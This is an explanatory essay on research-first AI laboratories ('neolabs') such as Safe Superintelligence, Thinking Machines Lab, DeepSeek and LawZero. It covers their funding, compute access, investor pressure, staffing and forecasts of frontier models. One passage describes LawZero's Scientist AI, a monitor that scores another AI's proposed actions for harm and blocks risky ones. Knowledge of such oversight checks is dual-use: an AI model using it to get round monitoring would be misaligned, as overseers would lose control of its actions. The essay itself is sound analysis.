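Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, just before it disbanded the safety team he had led with Leike. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company had no products to compete with its research for chips. SSI is now one of the best-funded research-first laboratories and probably the most secretive.

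### One goal and one product

Safe Superintelligence promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" in its founding statement. It planned to research capabilities and safety together, increasing capabilities as fast as it could while keeping safety ahead. With nothing else to sell, it would have no product cycles to distract its staff, and its business model would keep the work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

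The founders didn't explain that business model. Hetzner (2024) noted that month that it was unclear how they would pay the bills or earn their investors a return. Sutskever still had no answer in November 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI would focus on research and that ways to make money would become clear later.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion more the following April at $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Investors had raised its valuation more than sixfold in seven months without seeing a published result. In June 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy the company. SSI refused, but Gross left for Meta and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

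SSI is partly protected from the market because it has no customers to lose. A rival's launch doesn't oblige it to move chips from a long project to the next update, whereas Sutskever's old team at OpenAI had to defend its share of compute every quarter. But SSI still depends on investors, staff and chip suppliers.

### Whether less money is enough

By November 2025 Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had raised $3 billion, much less than the companies it hoped to overtake. Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that the gap in research money was a lot smaller, because other companies spend much of what they raise on inference. They also need engineers and salespeople, he said, and their researchers spend time on product features.

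The imagined laboratory, for example, uses 90 of its 100 units of compute to serve its customers and produce a full monthly update. The remaining ten are too few for the three-year programme. A laboratory with no customers could run the same programme with 25 units in total.

Patel answered that companies like OpenAI were reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, not counting inference. Sutskever replied that they divide their research compute among many projects. If SSI spent its $3 billion over three years, all of it on chips, it would have $1 billion a year for one idea. OpenAI, with $5 billion a year, could spend at least that much on each idea only if it tested five or fewer. But OpenAI can move money to an idea that starts to look promising, and SSI may have more than one idea to test.

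Sutskever also argued that proving an idea takes much less compute than building the best system with it. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that people recognised the transformer's importance only as they tested it at larger scales. He asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer without a frontier laboratory's chips. Sutskever agreed about the history but thought SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas to itself and everyone else.

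Eight months later Sutskever had found a way to get ten times as much. In July 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would give it access to its newest systems, Vera Rubin. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The deal fits his argument if the first $3 billion was for finding an idea and the rest is for building something with it. It would also make sense if Patel was right and SSI couldn't settle the matter at a small scale.

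### Nvidia's money

Nvidia and SSI did not disclose the size of the investment. The Economist put it at $5 billion, which brought SSI's total to $8 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI expected to reach the tenfold increase in compute within 12 months.

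Nvidia said it had invested after getting a rare look at SSI's research, and its engineers presumably have higher standards than most investors. But Nvidia also sells chips, and Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, thought SSI would probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. If SSI spends $4 billion of the $5 billion that way and Nvidia keeps 70 per cent of it as gross profit (both invented figures), Nvidia gets back $2.8 billion. It then has only $2.2 billion at risk, so it can accept worse odds than an ordinary investor. This assumes Nvidia couldn't have sold the same chips to someone else, which is doubtful while chips are scarce.

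### Two reasons to show something sooner

SSI's original plan was to go straight to superintelligence. Sutskever told Patel that he still saw a lot of merit in staying out of what he called the rat race, but gave two reasons why SSI might change its plan.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) can go without releasing anything for as long as its investors' money lasts, but if superintelligence is 15 years off, the company will probably need something to sell before then.

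Sutskever's other reason was that people need to see powerful AI in order to understand it. He argued that watching an AI do something makes a stronger impression than any essay predicting it, which would leave most readers unmoved. He expected that seeing powerful AI would make companies more careful and governments more eager to act. He had come to give this reason more weight over the previous year, which he said might affect SSI's plans.

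Patel gave a further reason, similar to OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. He argued that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, found faults and corrected them, and he saw no reason why superintelligence should be different. Sutskever answered that SSI would release its AI gradually in any case, and that the only question was what to release first. He imagined a system like a brilliant 15-year-old, which knows little but learns any job quickly and would do much of its learning after release.

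That plan makes testing harder. If a model keeps learning after release, people using it a year later have a slightly different model from the one testers approved. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told Globes that constant learning might change a model's nature in unexpected ways.

### The launch that didn't come

In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company would launch a model that month. On 26 August Globes reported that some of SSI's investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, though it named nobody who had confirmed this and SSI did not comment. Globes also reported speculation that the model could update itself while reading a document.

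By 14 November, 29 months after its founding, SSI had released no model, product or paper, according to *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Nothing appears to have come out by early December. FutureSearch estimated a 5 per cent chance of any release or public demonstration before the end of the year, and a 42 per cent chance that SSI will have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

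If the investors did apply pressure, it produced no public result. SSI has kept its promise so far, but it has done so while it could raise $5 billion without publishing anything.

### How many such laboratories there are

Singh reported in October 2026 that The Economist had counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35 per cent, or at most ten, had a commercial offering. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

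Other counts range from 12 to 119. In GeekWire in May, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni listed 12 laboratories that were each worth over $1 billion and had no product on general sale. The investment firm Radical Ventures counted more than 40 neolabs. Another investor, Leonis Capital, found 119, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026).

| Count | What it includes | Laboratories | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
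| Etzioni | Worth over $1 billion, with no product on general sale | 12 | about $30 billion |
| The Economist | Neolabs founded over two years, with or without products | 29 | $23 billion |
| Radical Ventures | Start-ups seeking long-term technical breakthroughs, over three years | over 40 | $40 billion |
| Leonis Capital | A broad group that includes robotics and AI for science, since 2024 | 119 | $94.3 billion |

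Etzioni's twelve laboratories had raised more than The Economist's 29, but more than half of his total belongs to Project Prometheus, a company co-founded by Jeff Bezos, which had raised $16.2 billion. The Economist probably left it out, since that sum and SSI's $8 billion would together exceed its total of $23 billion. Etzioni also did not count two limited research releases as products, though others might. Radical Ventures invests in many of these laboratories and ends its article by inviting founders to get in touch, so it has a reason to present the field as large and growing.

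Funding is unequal, with SSI alone accounting for about a third of The Economist's total. The other 28 laboratories had raised about $540 million each on average, roughly a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

Most of this money is for capability research. Radical Ventures sorts the laboratories seeking general intelligence into six categories based on the technique they are pursuing, such as learning from simulated worlds or generating whole blocks of text at once. None of the categories is safety research.

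### Thinking Machines Lab and an early product

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. She was quicker than Sutskever to sell a product. By that autumn, the company had launched Tinker, a service that lets researchers and companies adapt existing models to their own needs.

Murati's company released a product early, but some of its founders still left. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. Also in January, a funding round that would have valued the company at nearly $50 billion collapsed, according to CzechCrunch's *Vybral 40 miliard, pak ho skoro rozložily vnitřní spory*. Murati also turned down an approach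 from Meta that some founders had wanted to accept.

Thinking Machines recovered with help from its supplier, Nvidia. In March Nvidia invested in the company and agreed to a deployment of at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. That is about five times the capacity OpenAI had in 2023. By July Thinking Machines employed about 200 people, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*.

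That month Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, which anyone can download and modify. The company's *Inkling* (2026) describes a network of 975 billion parameters that uses 41 billion of them at a time. The company said that stronger models existed, and Inkling first ranked thirteenth in one index of about a hundred models. The company had used other developers' open models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.5, to produce some of Inkling's early training data. It gives Inkling away and plans to make its money from Tinker.

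CzechCrunch reports one encouraging trial, in which the hedge fund Bridgewater used Tinker to adapt an open model to its financial documents. The adapted model beat the most expensive versions of ChatGPT and Claude on that work and was about 13 times cheaper to run. FutureSearch thinks Thinking Machines could become a great business without ever having a frontier model. If it does, its investors may be content, but its long-term research will have to compete with a product.

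### Core Automation and research done by AI

Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI to work on continual learning, founded Core Automation in early 2026. He also wants AI to do most of the laboratory's research, which would let a small team attempt more and leave fewer people for rivals to hire away.

A laboratory of this kind depends heavily on how good its AI models are at research, and the best ones belong to the companies it hopes to overtake. If those companies keep their strongest models for themselves, as Ruthenis feared, the laboratory will have to use weaker ones or build its own first.

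In *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026), FutureSearch raises a related doubt about Discovery Loop, which also aims to automate research. Jeff Dean founded the company in August 2026 after leaving Google. FutureSearch expects it to run on other companies' models for a long time. Even if the automation works, Discovery Loop might end up selling it to whichever company builds AGI.

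### DeepSeek and a patron with his own fund

Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it with profits from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. The fund had already bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips for its own work. Because Liang controlled both the fund and the laboratory, no outside investor could set him a deadline. In a 2024 interview, he said that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but American restrictions on advanced chips were.

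Like Bell Labs, DeepSeek had its research paid for by a business that didn't depend on the results. Unlike SSI, it published its methods and let people download its models, so outsiders could judge the work within months. Much of its capability research aimed to get more from each chip, which helps keep its prices low. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nova empresa da 'mãe do ChatGPT' lança primeiro modelo de IA; conheça*, Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 can cost a hundredth as much per unit of text as American ones such as Claude Fable 5.

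DeepSeek attracted users with low prices in 2026, but that doesn't put it ahead of the American frontier laboratories. Its history suggests that a laboratory can protect long-term capability research without keeping it secret, at least if its funder doesn't need to profit from exclusive knowledge. Few researchers have a hedge fund to support them, though, and one fund's profits cover a smaller share of training costs as those costs rise.

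### LawZero and safety without a product

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. LawZero does foundational safety research, and its main project, Scientist AI, is an attempt to build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. The system could be used to check another AI's proposed actions, estimating the probability that each would cause harm and blocking those for which the estimate was too high.

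LawZero has no shareholders, so it can publish a method without worrying that rivals will profit from it. It could also succeed without training a frontier model, if a frontier laboratory adopted its guardrail. But that laboratory would have to be willing to use its own chips for it.

Donors provide less money than investors. LawZero's $30 million is less than half of 1 per cent of what SSI has raised, and at the launch Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. A nonprofit funded this way has no customers to satisfy, but it has to persuade its donors again long before it can finish a five-year programme.

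### What wears the protection away

Most venture capital funds have a fixed life of ten years, after which they must return money to their investors. According to WIPO (2020), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, managers can extend this by a few years but tend to avoid companies that won't be ready for a sale or stock-market listing in time.

Sutskever said in late 2025 that AI able to learn as people do and then surpass them was 5 to 20 years away, according to FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026). That puts its arrival between 2030 and 2045. A ten-year fund that opened in 2024 closes in 2034. If every year in his range were equally likely, the chance of such AI arriving before the fund closed would be about 27 per cent, or 47 per cent with a three-year extension.

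Investors can leave earlier by selling their shares if they can find buyers, so in practice the protection lasts as long as people are willing to buy into each new round. Leonis Capital observed that strong demand for one round often becomes the argument for a higher price in the next. This can go on for years, but Thinking Machines' round failed in January, less than a year after the company was founded.

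Compute typically accounts for well over half of a neolab's spending, according to Radical Ventures, which thinks guaranteed multi-year access to chips is now harder to get than money. Reflection AI, a neolab that makes open-weight models, rents its compute for $150 million a month on a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. The $4.6 billion it has raised would cover the rent for 31 months if it paid for nothing else. SSI's $8 billion would last 53 months at that rate, long enough for a three-year programme but not a ten-year one.

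Pay is the remaining weakness. Mint reported that the biggest technology companies have offered individual researchers more than $300 million, and a handful of departures can badly damage a laboratory with about 50 employees, like SSI. Flapping Airplanes, which is trying to train models on much less data, avoids the bidding by hiring people at the start of their careers. It had 11 employees in January, including an 18-year-old still at school. This approach costs less, but if the research succeeds, larger companies may try to hire its staff too.

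Etzioni compares these laboratories to biotechnology start-ups, which also spend years on research before they have anything to sell. Biotech investors usually pay in instalments that depend on scientific results, whereas a neolab's investors hand over a very large sum at once because they trust the founders. This gives researchers much more freedom, since nobody can withhold the next instalment, but it also means that nobody outside the laboratory has to ask after two years whether the idea still looks right.

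### What would count as success

Etzioni calculates that if venture firms want ten times their money and eleven of his twelve laboratories return nothing, the last must be worth about $1.3 trillion. A laboratory that invented the next transformer, only for its rivals to use it, would fail by investors' standard even though it would be a success for anyone hoping for scientific progress.

FutureSearch asks when each of six neolabs will have a frontier model. A model qualifies if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index or if outside experts credibly judge it to be that good.

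| Laboratory | Raised | Expected compute, end of 2028 | Frontier model, median date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8 billion | 0.29 GW | April 2031 | 2027 to 2039 |
| Reflection AI | about $4.6 billion | 0.12 GW | October 2031 | 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines Lab | over $2 billion | 0.9 GW | January 2032 | 2028 to 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 0.16 GW | October 2036 | 2029 to never |
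| Discovery Loop | first round still open | 0.21 GW | January 2038 | 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | about $1 billion | 0.03 GW | June 2039 | 2030 to never |

Even the largest compute figure in the table is about half of what OpenAI had in 2025. FutureSearch concludes that people who fund neolabs must be betting against rapid AI progress, because if progress is rapid, OpenAI or Anthropic will build superintelligence first. The ranges are so wide that the order of the laboratories means little, but anyone who thinks current methods will suffice will find the general point hard to dispute.

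An index of language models is a poor test of some laboratories. AMI Labs, LeCun's new company, is trying to build AI that learns how the physical world works. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, wants AI to learn from its own experience instead of human data. Either could make an important discovery years before it had a model that ranked well on the index. Both will also have more time if current methods stall.

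A rival may build superintelligence before SSI does. SSI's safety research would then help only if it applied to the rival's models and SSI had shared it, so keeping it secret would make it much less useful.

SSI's silence is weak evidence that it is failing. OpenAI released ChatGPT seven years after its founding. At 29 months old, SSI's age in November 2026, OpenAI was still about a month away from publishing the first GPT model, and few people saw that model's importance when it appeared. Suppose SSI began with a 20 per cent chance of success, and that one in ten successful laboratories would have shown something within 29 months, while unsuccessful ones never would. On these invented figures, SSI's silence lowers its chance of success only to about 18 per cent.

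OpenAI is a flattering comparison for Safe Superintelligence (SSI), since people remember OpenAI because it succeeded. By the same age, OpenAI had also published dozens of papers and several widely used research tools. Outsiders could therefore judge it by its work, but they can judge SSI only by how long it has existed.

For people with short timelines, a verdict on SSI may come too late to be useful. FutureSearch's median date for a frontier model from SSI is April 2031, while Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts falls before the end of 2029. Judging SSI earlier would require results that others could check, such as a small model that learns from far less data than usual, or a safety method that another laboratory could try on its own models.
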